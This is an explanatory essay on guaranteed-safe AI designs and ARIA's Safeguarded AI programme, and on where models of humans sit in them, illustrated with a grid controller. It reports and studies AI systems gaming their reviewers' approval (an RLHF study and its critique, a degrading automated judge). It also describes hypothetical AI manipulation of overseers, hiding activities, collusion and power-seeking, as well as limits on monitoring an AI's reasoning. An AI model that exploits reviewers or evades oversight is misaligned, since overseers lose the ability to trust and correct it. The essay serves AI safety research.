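# Where guaranteed-safe AI programmes place human models

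## What is guaranteed-safe AI, and what counts as a model of a human?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of designs in which an AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee of safety, such as a proof that it will never cause a certain harm, or an upper limit on the probability that it will. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named the family and identified three components that its members share. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier establishes how far the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

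The ambition of guaranteed-safe AI comes from older branches of engineering. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. AI developers rely mostly on tests, which can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

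A guarantee against harm to people requires some knowledge of people, at least of what injures them and what risks they will tolerate. Guaranteed-safe designs differ in which component holds that knowledge.

### An AI controller for an electricity grid

An electricity grid is a convenient example. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding plan of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), listed grid balancing among the programme's possible demonstrations. ARIA still lists it on its *Safeguarded AI* page, though the programme now focuses on cybersecurity.

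Britain's grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). When customers draw more power than generators supply, the frequency falls, and a large enough fall can bring down the whole system. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, gives the limits that engineers work to: 49.5 Hz is the usual statutory minimum, and at 48.8 Hz automatic relays begin to disconnect customers. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz on 9 August 2019, in an event that affected over one million customers, according to Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026). (Ofgem is the energy regulator.)

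Suppose an AI controller takes over balancing the grid. Once a minute it reads the state of the grid, sets how much power each generator and battery should supply, and decides how much to hold in reserve. The world model is a set of equations that give the possible grid frequencies after each decision, allowing for power station breakdowns and changes in demand. The specification could be a single line requiring that the probability of the frequency falling to 48.8 Hz in any one year not exceed 1 in 30.

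That number comes from the *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) by the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's transmission system. NESO estimated that its proposed policy would leave a risk of one such event in 30 years. It presented this as the risk remaining after sensible spending, and Bell observes that NESO's method includes no way to judge what probability is acceptable. Somebody has to make that judgement before the figure can serve as a specification.

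Dalrymple and colleagues attach three conditions to their definition. The specification must encode the risks society is willing to accept, which people should ideally decide through collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification with respect to the world model. This guarantee can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computing time grows. The world model must cover every future effect of the system and its environment that is relevant to the specification and, if feasible, err on the side of including too much.

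In their formal version, a policy π is the controller's rule for choosing actions based on past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns to each policy and world model a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system is guaranteed-safe when the verifier's result lies in a permitted range. On the grid, ψ(π, m) could be the highest probability of a 48.8 Hz event within a year, across all the distributions that m allows, and the permitted range would be 0 to 1/30.

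Many AI systems learn to maximise an open-ended score. Dalrymple and colleagues instead require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimise further. Once the risk is below 1 in 30, lowering it further does not help the controller meet this specification.

The definition leaves out the solver, the component that searches for a plan, controller or proof that meets the specification. It also places no conditions on how the AI was produced. A neural network that nobody can interpret would qualify as the grid's controller if the verifier could establish the bound.

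### Why the guarantee is only as good as the world model

A specification about blackouts has no meaning without a world model. A verifier without one can check only how a controller's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a small error in a meter reading never causes a large change in the controller's commands. Whether a command leads to a blackout depends on the grid, which the world model describes with equations. The proof is about those equations, so it applies to the actual grid only as far as they describe it accurately.

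Bell found that NESO used a "single bus" model, which treats the whole country as one point with one frequency. On the real grid, the frequency differs from place to place after a disturbance, and relays can disconnect customers in one region while those in another stay connected. A correct proof based on the single-bus model could therefore fail to rule out a regional blackout. Bell does not reject the model, which runs fast and gives a useful first approximation, but he wants cautious settings to compensate for the effects it leaves out, and clearer evidence that its simulations match real events. NESO has since submitted further evidence, which it believes shows that they do. An argument over a guarantee would be similar, with engineers spending little time on the proof and a great deal on the model.

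Dalrymple and colleagues put the dependence into a formula. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system is safe over n steps on the model. The system is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 steps in a year. If ε is one in ten million, the formula gives about 95%, which leaves up to a 5% chance that the model fails during the year. The specification allows a total risk of 3.3%. Even a tiny rate of modelling error can add more risk than a limit like this allows, unless the world model includes an allowance for being wrong.

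*Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors can also enter through observations or the execution of an action. A grid controller whose model forecasts frequency very well may still cause a blackout if a meter is faulty or a battery fails to deliver the power the controller ordered. For this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over when the data depart from the model. A grid needs such a backup because simply switching off the controller would not solve the problem.

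A world model can treat uncertainty in two ways. A probabilistic model assigns a likelihood to each possibility, so a very rare surge in demand adds little to the total risk. A nondeterministic model gives a set of possible behaviours without likelihoods, and the guarantee must hold for all of them.

Britain's grid rules contain something close to both. They list "secured events", such as the loss of a single generating unit, and the operator, NESO, must keep the grid within its limits if any one of them happens. In its frequency report, by contrast, NESO weights the impact of each event by its probability. This works well for common faults, but there are few data on several failures happening at once, so NESO sets those likelihoods conservatively. A bound based on them therefore depends partly on engineers' judgement.

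### Finding a proof and checking one

The case for using a powerful and poorly understood solver is that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a person many tries, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, no matter who found it or how. The same is true of proofs. A computer may search for a very long time before it finds one, but a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker, so people who understand it don't need to read the proof.

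A solver provides its evidence as a proof certificate. A written-out proof may be unattainable when the controller is a neural network, so Ammann suggests using a compact mathematical object instead in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan that ARIA published in May 2026. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero when the grid runs exactly as it should and positive in every other state, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If the controller's orders always make this quantity shrink, the grid must settle back after a disturbance. Finding a suitable function for a national grid is very hard, and Ammann would use AI to search for one. Checking that a given function has the required property is far easier.

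Checking a proof does not show whether the requirement is the right one. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). Proof certificates help only with verification. As proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specification and the assumptions around it, which Ammann describes as the things people most need to audit.

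### What counts as a human model

A human model is any representation, explicit or learned, that a system can use to predict what people want, approve of or do. This definition is broad, following *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay on the case for building advanced AI without such models. The essay applies the term to systems that learn from people's stated preferences, choices or approval, and to systems that imitate human thought or behaviour without aiming to capture preferences.

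What people want, what they approve of and what they do can come apart, and the grid has examples of each.

A model of what people want would estimate how much reliability customers would give up for lower bills. NESO's 2025 proposal would save an estimated £96 million a year by running the grid with less inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines that slows a fall in frequency. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what an interruption costs people. Bell doubts that anyone can estimate this cost confidently, because it varies with what people are using the power for, how long the interruption lasts and whether they have an alternative.

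A model of what people approve of would predict whether the responsible officials will approve a plan. When NESO put its proposal to an industry panel in May 2025, four members voted for it and three abstained. A system could learn to forecast such votes without learning anything about whether the plan would maintain the electricity supply. It could also learn how to present a plan to win votes. Song and colleagues cite a known case of the same problem, in which training a chatbot to give answers users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions.

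A model of what people do would predict electricity demand. Bell warns that "smart" tariffs may cause many devices to switch on at once when a new pricing period begins. Predicting that jump in demand requires knowing the tariffs and people's habits, but not whether the devices' owners would welcome the result.

Wants are the hardest of these to model, because nobody can observe them directly. *Thoughts on Human Models* distinguishes people's actual preferences (what they would want upon reflection) from the procedures they use to evaluate those preferences, such as approving of something that looks good in the time available. The essay treats all human models as models of these procedures. A model of what people want is therefore always an inference from what they say, approve of or do, and it may be wrong even where it predicts all of these well.

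Human models can also be implicit. A table of electricity demand for each half-hour doesn't mention people, but its morning rise and evening peak reflect when they get up and cook. According to the essay, even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Under such a broad definition, almost every useful component contains some sort of human model, so it is of little use to ask only whether one is present. The 1-in-30 limit counts because it contains one fact about what risk people will tolerate. A language model that has read much of the internet also counts, but a system could do far more with it, such as predict how a particular official will react to a particular sentence.

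### Four places where a human model can sit

A guaranteed-safe design also has a drafter, an AI system that proposes specifications or world models, and an approver, a person who accepts or rejects them. Counting the drafter, the design has four places that can hold a human model.

| Place | Its job | What the grid example would hold there |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | States which outcomes are acceptable | The 1-in-30 limit, a record of the blackout risk that people accept |
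| World model | Describes how the grid responds to the controller | Patterns of demand: when people cook, heat their homes and charge their cars |
| Drafter | Helps people write the specification and the world model | A language model's knowledge of what engineers and customers mean, want and will sign off |
| Solver | Searches for a controller and a proof | Equations and limits alone, or else whatever it learned about people in training |

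The verifier has no separate row because a proof checker of a few hundred lines is too small to contain a human model. Weaker verifiers, which run large batches of tests or rely on trained networks, would need closer examination.

Designers choose how much each place holds. A specification can be one number, but Dalrymple and colleagues also allow specifications in which a neural network supplies the meaning of a concept such as harm, and they mention defining harm by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. Either would replace the fraction in the grid example with a rich human model. The world model can grow in the same way. Dalrymple wants models from different fields to connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand in a grid model. A grid model with that link contains a good deal about how people live.

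A rich human model is hardest to avoid in the drafter, which turns what people mean into mathematics. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to suggest specifications, criticise them and produce cases that satisfy one candidate specification but not another. A drafter for the grid might show an approver that a limit on the number of blackouts permits a single blackout lasting a week, whereas a limit on total hours without power does not. To recognise that this case is worth showing, the drafter needs some grasp of what the approver cares about.

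The published designs take two approaches to the solver. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and trains only on mathematics and computer science, so that it would have no significant knowledge of anything else. Dalrymple's own design instead adapts a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which has learned from a vast amount of human writing, to search for proofs. Both solvers would receive the same equations for the grid and the same limit of 1 in 30, but only the adapted frontier model would also have knowledge about the people who wrote them.

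## Why have some researchers wanted advanced AI to work without models of humans?

The idea of keeping models of people out of a powerful AI is older than guaranteed-safe AI. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, described a system that understands objects and technology very well but may model minds only in a few approved ways. In 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a fuller case in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Most practical proposals for safe AI at the time had the system learn what people want from their statements, choices or approval. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this approach carried risks that few researchers were trying to avoid, though they did not claim it was a mistake, and they asked for more work on systems that do without human models.

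Some of their arguments concern what a system knows about people, and others concern what it pursues. These can be separate questions for a solver adapted from a frontier model, which may know a great deal about people while searching only for a valid proof.

### Approval as an independent audit

The main example in *Thoughts on Human Models* is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers are fairly confident, but not certain, that it is safe. They run it in isolation on data from an invented city, then on stranger invented data. Each time it produces a sensible-looking plan, supported by arguments and statistics. The developers must then decide whether to run it on the real city's data and build the result.

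If a system has a model of transport but not of its reviewers, a plan that looks good probably is good, because the system couldn't have designed it merely to look good. If the system also has a model of what people approve of, the plan may look good partly because the system used that model to win approval. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, which makes the student's score a poorer guide to what they know. They want an independent audit, a check whose errors the system has had no chance to exploit. In a 2019 issue of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, similarly likened human approval to a test set, the data that researchers hold back from training so that they can measure a system's performance fairly.

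People also don't want to be fooled, and a system that had captured this preference correctly would avoid misleading them. But relying on this means trusting that the system has captured the preference correctly, which is what the audit should check.

Suppose the system submits 1,000 designs for audit, of which 200 (20%) are flawed, and reviewers pass 720 (90%) of the 800 sound designs. The table shows how much less effective the audit becomes as reviewers pass more of the flawed designs.

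| Share of flawed designs that pass | Total approved | Flawed designs among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 740 | 20 (2.7%) |
| 60% | 840 | 120 (14.3%) |
| 90% | 900 | 180 (20%) |

The system in the first row has no information about its reviewers. The system in the second row is no better at transport but has learned which flaws the reviewers miss. The reviewers would see only their approval rate rise from 74% to 84%, which would look like progress.

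Before the review, there are four sound designs for every flawed one. In the first row, a sound design is nine times as likely to pass as a flawed one, so approval raises the odds that a design is sound to 36 to 1. In the second row, it is only one and a half times as likely to pass, so approval raises the odds to 6 to 1. In the last row, sound and flawed designs are equally likely to pass, so approval leaves the odds at 4 to 1.

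A model of people could also improve the designs, for example by predicting how far passengers will walk to a station. If 60% of flawed designs pass, the model would have to cut the share of designs that are flawed from 20% to 4% to bring the share among approved designs back to 2.7%. In written comments on the essay, Shah judged the loss of independent audits far less important than making the system safe in the first place, which here means producing fewer flawed designs. He added that a system whose behaviour meets people's preferences must already contain some information about those preferences, so no useful audit is entirely independent.

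Kumar and Garrabrant accept that removing human models does not solve the whole problem. In "outer-loop" optimisation, engineers who reject a design try to repair the system that produced it, and after many rounds they may be left with a system whose flaws they cannot see. "In-loop" optimisation happens inside the system, when it checks candidate plans against its model of the reviewers before submitting any. Kumar and Garrabrant expect in-loop pressure to be much stronger because it acts more often. A computer might screen a million plans in an afternoon, while engineers might manage a dozen rounds of repair in a year.

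In the example, rejecting designs does harm only when engineers' repairs turn visible flaws into hidden ones. If they instead discarded each rejected design and drew a new one from the same system, the share of approved designs with flaws would stay at 2.7%.

Researchers dispute the evidence that training teaches AI systems to exploit human reviewers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a language model to score well with a second model that imitated human ratings. They gave people three minutes to judge each of its answers about a long passage. People accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before this training and 65.1% after it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit.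 They corrected the bugs for one experiment and found no evidence for the original claim, though they call this counter-evidence partial in their full critique.

Results with an automated judge are clearer. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model proposed improvements to other models, and a fixed judge predicted how well each would work. At step 16 of training, 18% of the proposals that the judge rewarded were actually below average for their group. This share rose to 46% at step 64 and 55% at step 128. When the paper's own method, LM2LM, replaced the fixed judge, the share stayed between 30% and 36%. The fixed judge may have failed because the proposals became unfamiliar to it, rather than because the proposer learned its weaknesses, but in either case the proposals it rewarded became less trustworthy.

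The decline happened during training on the judge's rewards. A developer who removes all knowledge of reviewers from a system and then trains it on their approval should therefore expect the audit problem to return. The audit argument depends mostly on what training rewards, although a system that already understands its reviewers has less to learn.

### Errors in what the system pursues

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary bugs. Developers might have a sound theory of safe AI and still make a coding mistake that causes a system meant for one limited task to pursue some objective without restraint. Their simple example is a flipped sign, which makes the system minimise what it should maximise. If the objective is abstract, such as solving puzzles, the system might still treat people as obstacles, which could be disastrous. But if the objective accurately represents human values,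 the flipped sign would make the system seek out whatever people most want to avoid.

Yudkowsky (2017) raised an earlier version of this concern about incorrectly encoded values in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, which deals with outcomes worse than extinction. An AI that maximises our exact values V is one small error away from an AI that minimises V. Yudkowsky expects that adding a decoy to the objective would not solve this problem. The decoy would make the worst possible event something harmless, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper, so that an AI with a flipped sign would mass-produce those pieces of paper. But he expects a capable AI to notice that the decoy is the only reason anyone would ever cause the event, and to leave the decoy out of its successors. He prefers to give an early AI limited tasks and no full account of human values, so that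 it lacks the information needed to identify the worst outcomes.

The electricity grid is a small example of the difference. If a bug made the controller seek blackouts, customers would suffer, but the 1-in-30 limit contains no information about which customers would suffer most. A specification that used a neural network to define harm might contain that information.

Even an AI with a correct objective can be exploited through threats. If it cares about people's welfare, a blackmailer can influence it by threatening to hurt them, which would not work on an AI that cares only about puzzles. Yudkowsky observes that a full account of human values would also show which threat would be most effective.

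Shah finds neither argument persuasive. He doubts that anyone will build a general-purpose optimiser, give it a mathematical description of human values and have no way to correct it afterwards. On threats, he would rather have an AI that shares people's values and can be threatened than one that doesn't share them. One possible answer is that an AI could share people's values and still handle blackmail badly, and that this failure would be less dangerous if it didn't involve everything people care about.

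Both arguments depend on the system's objective. Flipping the sign of a theorem prover's objective gives it no reason to hurt anyone, even if it has a lot of information about suffering. Kumar and Garrabrant would still prefer it to have less of that information, since a bug can also change how a system uses the information it has.

### Dangers that come from knowledge

Manipulation requires knowledge of people. A system with a good psychological model can work out which mistakes its overseers tend to make, which loopholes they will miss and how they will react to what it does. Kumar and Garrabrant say that such a system could, for example, break into supposedly secure computers, hide its activities or manipulate people directly. The system also needs a reason to do these things, such as a goal that its overseers would obstruct. Removing human models takes away the knowledge it needs, though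 not any such reason. Shah accepts this argument.

"Mind crime" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for mistreating minds that exist inside a computer. A very detailed model of a person might itself feel pleasure or pain. An AI transit planner that simulated thousands of commuters in such detail and then deleted them could do serious wrong, even if it produced an excellent timetable. The concern applies whatever the system's goals are, because it depends only on what the system computes. Shah gives it little weight if AI turns out to share human values, since people would then presumably stop the practice fairly soon.

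The last argument is that modelling humans could produce unexpected agents. People pursue goals, so a system that learns to predict them well may develop a component that pursues goals of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modelling adds only a little to this risk, and Shah agrees that it is small.

All of these dangers depend heavily on how detailed the human model is. A table of electricity demand for each half-hour has no feelings or goals and would be of little use for deceiving an engineer. Arbital's proposal therefore permitted a restricted class of human models, but it also required a reliable way to notice whenever the AI was modelling a person. This included cases where the AI was modelling something else that people partly affect, such as almost anything on a power grid.

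### What makes human models hard to avoid

Kumar and Garrabrant concede several difficulties, the first of which is making such an AI useful. Even if an AI could prove any theorem, or build any object atom by atom, without knowing anything about people, somebody would still have to turn that ability into a better future, and Kumar and Garrabrant do not know how. Either humans alone or systems without human models would have to translate useful tasks into precise problems that do not depend on people.

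A second difficulty is that human models can be implicit, since it is hard even to state the transit task without saying something about passengers. Precise specifications are a third, because they usually leave out something people care about. Researchers have responded by letting the machine infer more of what its users mean, which seems hard to do without modelling them. Finally, reproducing human thinking may be the best way to perform some tasks, and information about human preferences could be hard to separate out.

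Shah's objection in the Alignment Newsletter goes further. He argued that people want very specific behaviour from AI, so a useful system needs a lot of information from them, and a system that understands this information has at least an implicit human model. He concluded that an AI without one would not be very useful, and that people would build something else. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had made the same prediction in a comment on Arbital's proposal, saying it would be shocking if people gave up so much ability for safety. He also doubted the safety gain, arguing that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

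Even so, Kumar and Garrabrant listed existing work that avoids human models, including methods for interrupting an AI safely, measures of its side effects, containment, and AI systems with clear formal specifications. The last of these is similar to the solver in guaranteed-safe AI. Knowing what people find convincing does not help a solver get a false proof past a proof checker. But people still have to approve the specification and the world model, and the audit problem can reappear there, especially if an AI drafts them.

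### Garrabrant and Shah on overseeing an AI's reasoning

By February 2021, when he discussed the subject with Shah in a recorded conversation, Garrabrant's main reason had become the difficulty of monitoring a powerful system's reasoning. If the system's job is physics, any sign that it is reasoning about people is a warning. But if its job or training involves people, overseers must distinguish acceptable reasoning about them from manipulation, and the two may look almost the same. Garrabrant thought 20 years of hard work might produce tools that can tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but he had no hope of tools that could tell acceptable reasoning about people from manipulation.

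Shah preferred to treat human modelling as a matter of degree, on a scale from 0 to 10. He thought the task matters more than the training method, because a system for sales and marketing will learn a lot about people however its developers train it, while one for physics will learn much less. For this reason, he favoured steering AI towards science and engineering.

They then considered the feedback a system receives. Feedback on results can be nearly independent of people, because an experiment comes out the same whoever runs it. But when people give feedback on the process, by judging the steps of a system's reasoning, the system can learn about them in order to satisfy them. Shah said he had not appreciated this before the conversation. He guessed, with a figure he admitted making up, that such feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only about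 1% in a marketing system.

He still counted this as a reason not to avoid human models. Human oversight of a system's reasoning could make the system much safer, and a strict ban on human models would rule that oversight out. Developers would have to let the system learn to reason by a process like evolution, with nobody checking whether its methods were the intended ones. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real danger but considered it different in kind from undetected manipulation. He wanted researchers to study both approaches because he was satisfied with neither. Shah thought plans that relied on oversight were more than a hundred times as likely to work as plans that didn't.

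Much of their disagreement was about how well people can oversee an AI that models them. Guaranteed-safe AI reduces the need to settle that question for the solver, because a proof checker gives feedback only on results. This holds only where people can state the task precisely enough for a proof to cover what they care about.

Shah's assessment also depended on how capable the system was. He mostly accepted that an AI somewhat more capable than people would be safer if it knew little about them, since it could hardly plan a successful betrayal. He was far more afraid of a vastly more capable AI, because if it had goals of its own, it might want more resources, study the outside world to get them, and quickly learn about people in the process. Garrabrant saw AI without human models as a temporary way to obtain better technology, and accepted that human values would have to come in later.

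## How does ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme divide the work?

The Safeguarded AI programme grew out of a proposal to organise advanced AI like a public agency, with separate parts to suggest plans, judge them and carry them out. Eric Drexler described the general idea in *The Open Agency Model*. Dalrymple developed it into a detailed architecture in 2022 and into ARIA's programme in 2024. ARIA has since cancelled part of the programme and now expects general-purpose AI models from outside to do much of the work.

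### Drexler's open agency

Drexler contrasts an open agency with a single agent that holds its own goals and makes its own plans, possibly in a form nobody can read. In an open agency, people prompt several AI models with a goal, and the models generate many different plans. Other models criticise and compare the plans to help select one. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within fixed budgets and deadlines, while independent monitors check the results. Drexler thinks this suits projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He accepts that a single agent may work well for a narrow task that needs fast decisions, such as driving a car.

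Drexler separates the roles in an open agency, but he notes that a large, very capable model could in principle fill any or all of them. The planner may therefore still know a great deal about people.

One commenter on Drexler's essay calculated that people convey little information by choosing among finished plans. Picking one plan out of four billion gives the system about 32 bits, since 2³² is roughly 4.3 billion, while a plan for an advanced task would take at least thousands of bytes. Anything else that makes the chosen plan acceptable must come from another source, such as what the models learned about people in training. The commenter suggested that people compare pairs of plans repeatedly, with each comparison adding a little information. Dalrymple's architecture instead has people write down what they want before any planning starts.

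### The parts of the 2022 architecture

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), Dalrymple, writing under his online name, davidad, proposed a system that would help end the period of greatest danger from AI without creating worse dangers. Kolly and Segerie write in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which Dalrymple proofread, that he took the architecture's name and many of its high-level ideas from Drexler. The architecture separates learning about the world and people's wishes from planning, and planning from acting. Dalrymple's precedent was MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of a game and then plans with it.

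Modellers are AI services that turn scientific data and ideas from human experts into pieces of a formal world model. Dalrymple wanted to reduce the experts' work to something like reviewing code. For the electricity grid, a modeller might propose equations for how a wind farm responds to a fall in frequency, and an engineer would accept, correct or reject them. Other modellers would look for sequences of events that the current model permits but that people would find very surprising, because these point to a mistake in either the model or people's expectations.

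Elicitors turn people's statements about what they want into requirements in the formal language of the world model. Some would look for outcomes that satisfy every requirement written so far but that people would strongly disapprove of. This search, like the search for surprises, requires a model of people. Kolly and Segerie assign both modelling and elicitation to language models.

The next part, the solver, uses model-based reinforcement learning, which here means training a system by trial and error inside the world model to earn a high score. The solver receives the world model and several possible weightings of the requirements, and produces a policy for each weighting. Because the world model is a set of probability distributions, each policy has to perform well across the whole set.

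A verified simulator receives the solver's current policy and returns simulated runs in which the unknowns turn out badly for that policy. It uses a method called branch and bound. To find a policy's highest possible blackout risk, the simulator would divide the possible combinations of wind, demand and faults into regions and calculate an upper limit on the risk in each. If it has already found a case with a risk of 2%, it can discard every region whose limit is below 2% and divide the rest further. An AI model can suggest which region to divide next. A bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't make the final bound wrong. Dalrymple also thought that AI systems confined to such suggestions would have little opportunity to collude or to seek power in the real world.

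A bargaining solver receives the candidate policies and calculates how well each one serves every stakeholder. It then selects a policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative would benefit one stakeholder without making another worse off. Suppose grid policy A scores 8 for households and 2 for factories, B scores 6 and 5, and C scores 5 and 4. The solver rejects C because B is better for both groups. Choosing between A and B requires a bargaining rule. A standard one is to multiply each policy's scores and choose the policy with the highest product, which here is B, with 30 to A's 16.

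In the final review, stakeholders receive reports on the chosen policy and on what is likely to happen without it, then decide whether to deploy the policy, for example by a weighted majority vote. A deployed policy would work at a high level and delegate to narrower policies, which might write code, control a robot or talk to a patient. Kolly and Segerie suggest a time limit of a week for the main policy and a minute for the narrow ones. A policy that talks to patients must have some model of how they speak and react, so human models can also appear in what the solver produces.

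### What the solver was supposed to know

In a footnote about tampering with sensors, Dalrymple called the formal world model "the sole source of information for the central model-based RL optimizer". The solver's only information about people would be what the world model and the requirements contained, and it would have no access to news stories, customer complaints or transcripts of the elicitors' conversations.

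Kolly and Segerie's account, published four months later, is less strict. In it, language models suggest initial policies to the solver, and training then refines them. Unlike suggestions to the simulator about which region to divide next, these can affect which policy the solver finds, so they could bring a language model's knowledge of people into the result.

Dalrymple divided the work according to what people can understand. People would have to understand anything an AI learned about the world before it could have large effects, and they would discard the parts they could not follow. He thought this was feasible for world models but not for policies, which would need proofs instead. Go, for example, has simple rules, but the best policies for playing it are beyond anything people understand.

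He expected modelling to consist mostly of organising existing science, while planning would need engineering ingenuity much faster than any human's. The planning component, which would have the most inventive intelligence, would therefore have received the least information about people.

A commenter on the 2022 post pointed out that a search powerful enough to find such a policy can also exploit gaps in the theorem meant to make it safe. If the world model omits some way of harming people, the search may find a policy that harms them in that way and still passes the proof. Dalrymple's simulator looks for the worst case, but only among the possibilities the world model includes.

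Kolly and Segerie worried about the plan's cost, its many parts and the politics of deciding who the stakeholders are. They thought the main difficulty was that AI capable enough to formalise the world model would already have passed the point where it could publish papers at a leading machine-learning conference. They believed AI could start to improve itself at that point, so they thought the plan required firm international coordination. In a later review, one of the two wrote that their main concern was the lack of prototypes. Nobody had built even the toy version based on the video game *Super Mario* that the original explanation had proposed as an early project.

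### The 2024 gatekeeper

The first version of Dalrymple's thesis for ARIA appeared in February 2024. He then added a note to his 2022 post saying that the thesis had made the post largely outdated, though he still considered the programme an open agency architecture.

At the centre of the thesis is a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keeps that AI within agreed limits. Dalrymple wanted to build it from three adapted copies of a frontier model:

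1. The first would work with human experts to write the world model and the specification.
2. The second would search for proofs that the system stays within its limits, and produce certificates for a proof checker.
3. The third would go through further training until it became a neural network that is easy to verify. This network would be the controller.

For the grid, the first copy would help engineers write equations and specify the 1-in-30 limit on blackouts. The third copy would be trained as a controller, and the second would try to prove that the controller respects the limit. If the second copy could not prove this, its attempt might yield a specific example, such as a calm evening when two power stations break down, to use in the next round of training. A simpler backup policy with stronger guarantees would take over whenever verification of the main policy failed.

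This plan drops the idea that the solver should learn only from the world model. Both the proof searcher and the controller begin as frontier models, which already know a great deal about people. Training may shrink the controller or simplify its structure, which may remove some of that knowledge. But Dalrymple asks only that the resulting controller be verifiable, and sets no limit on what it may know about people.

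The thesis split the work into three technical areas, each of which was meant to answer a common doubt about guaranteed safety.

- *Scaffolding* answered the doubt that anyone can formally specify safety in the real world. It covered the mathematics, the software for storing models and checking proofs, the interfaces for people, and research on how groups should agree on acceptable risks. According to ARIA's *Funded projects* page, the mathematicians' intended output is a single definition, as long as a dissertation, of the languages for world models, specifications, controllers and certificates.
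- *Machine learning* answered the doubt that AI trained to meet such a specification could compete with ordinary AI. One institution would adapt the frontier models.
- *Applications* answered the doubt that anybody would use the result. Two to four teams would each try the workflow in a different field.

Machine learning was to take place in secret, under a board whose only mission was to ensure that the benefits to humanity far outweighed the risks. Dalrymple reasoned that a method for making AI reliably satisfy any specification would work equally well for a harmful one. The gatekeeper does not protect against bad goals, so the thesis relies on the people who approve the specification. It also requires teams of people to audit the world model.

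### The pivot of 2025 and 2026

ARIA planned to award £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine-learning area. It funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals, and published the call for the final stage on 25 June 2025. It stopped the competition before choosing a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published that November, Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities he had planned to pay for would soon arrive without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have rejected every proposal.

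The programme would build better tools for everyone's models instead of training special models to use its tools. ARIA plans to release the tools as open source, so that AI companies can also use them in training. Dalrymple pointed out that a proof checker gives feedback that a model can't easily game, because a proof has to cover every case while a set of tests covers only some.

ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. Those applications were originally meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with far less risk than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan relied on the possibility that developers would not openly release dangerous dual-use AI. According to ARIA's programme page, rapid progress has proved this hypothesis false.

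Dalrymple became the programme's technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on it since before its launch, replaced him as director. In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann moves the £18 million to tooling, which is about 31% of the programme's £59 million. She gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, and international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI in general, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. (ARIA renumbered its technical areas after the cancellation, so "TA2" meant machine learning in older documents and means applications in newer ones.)

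Ammann's plan assumes large "fleets" of AI agents that write software, models and proofs faster than people can read them. One tool would be a database that accepts a new theorem only with a valid proof, so agents could build on each other's results without having to trust each other. Other tools would show people the hidden assumptions and edge cases that most need their attention. If these tools work, a small human team could supervise a much larger fleet of agents.

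The plan still depends partly on the agents themselves. Ammann says that people should not have to trust them blindly, but that their usefulness depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. She lists among the programme's open questions whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

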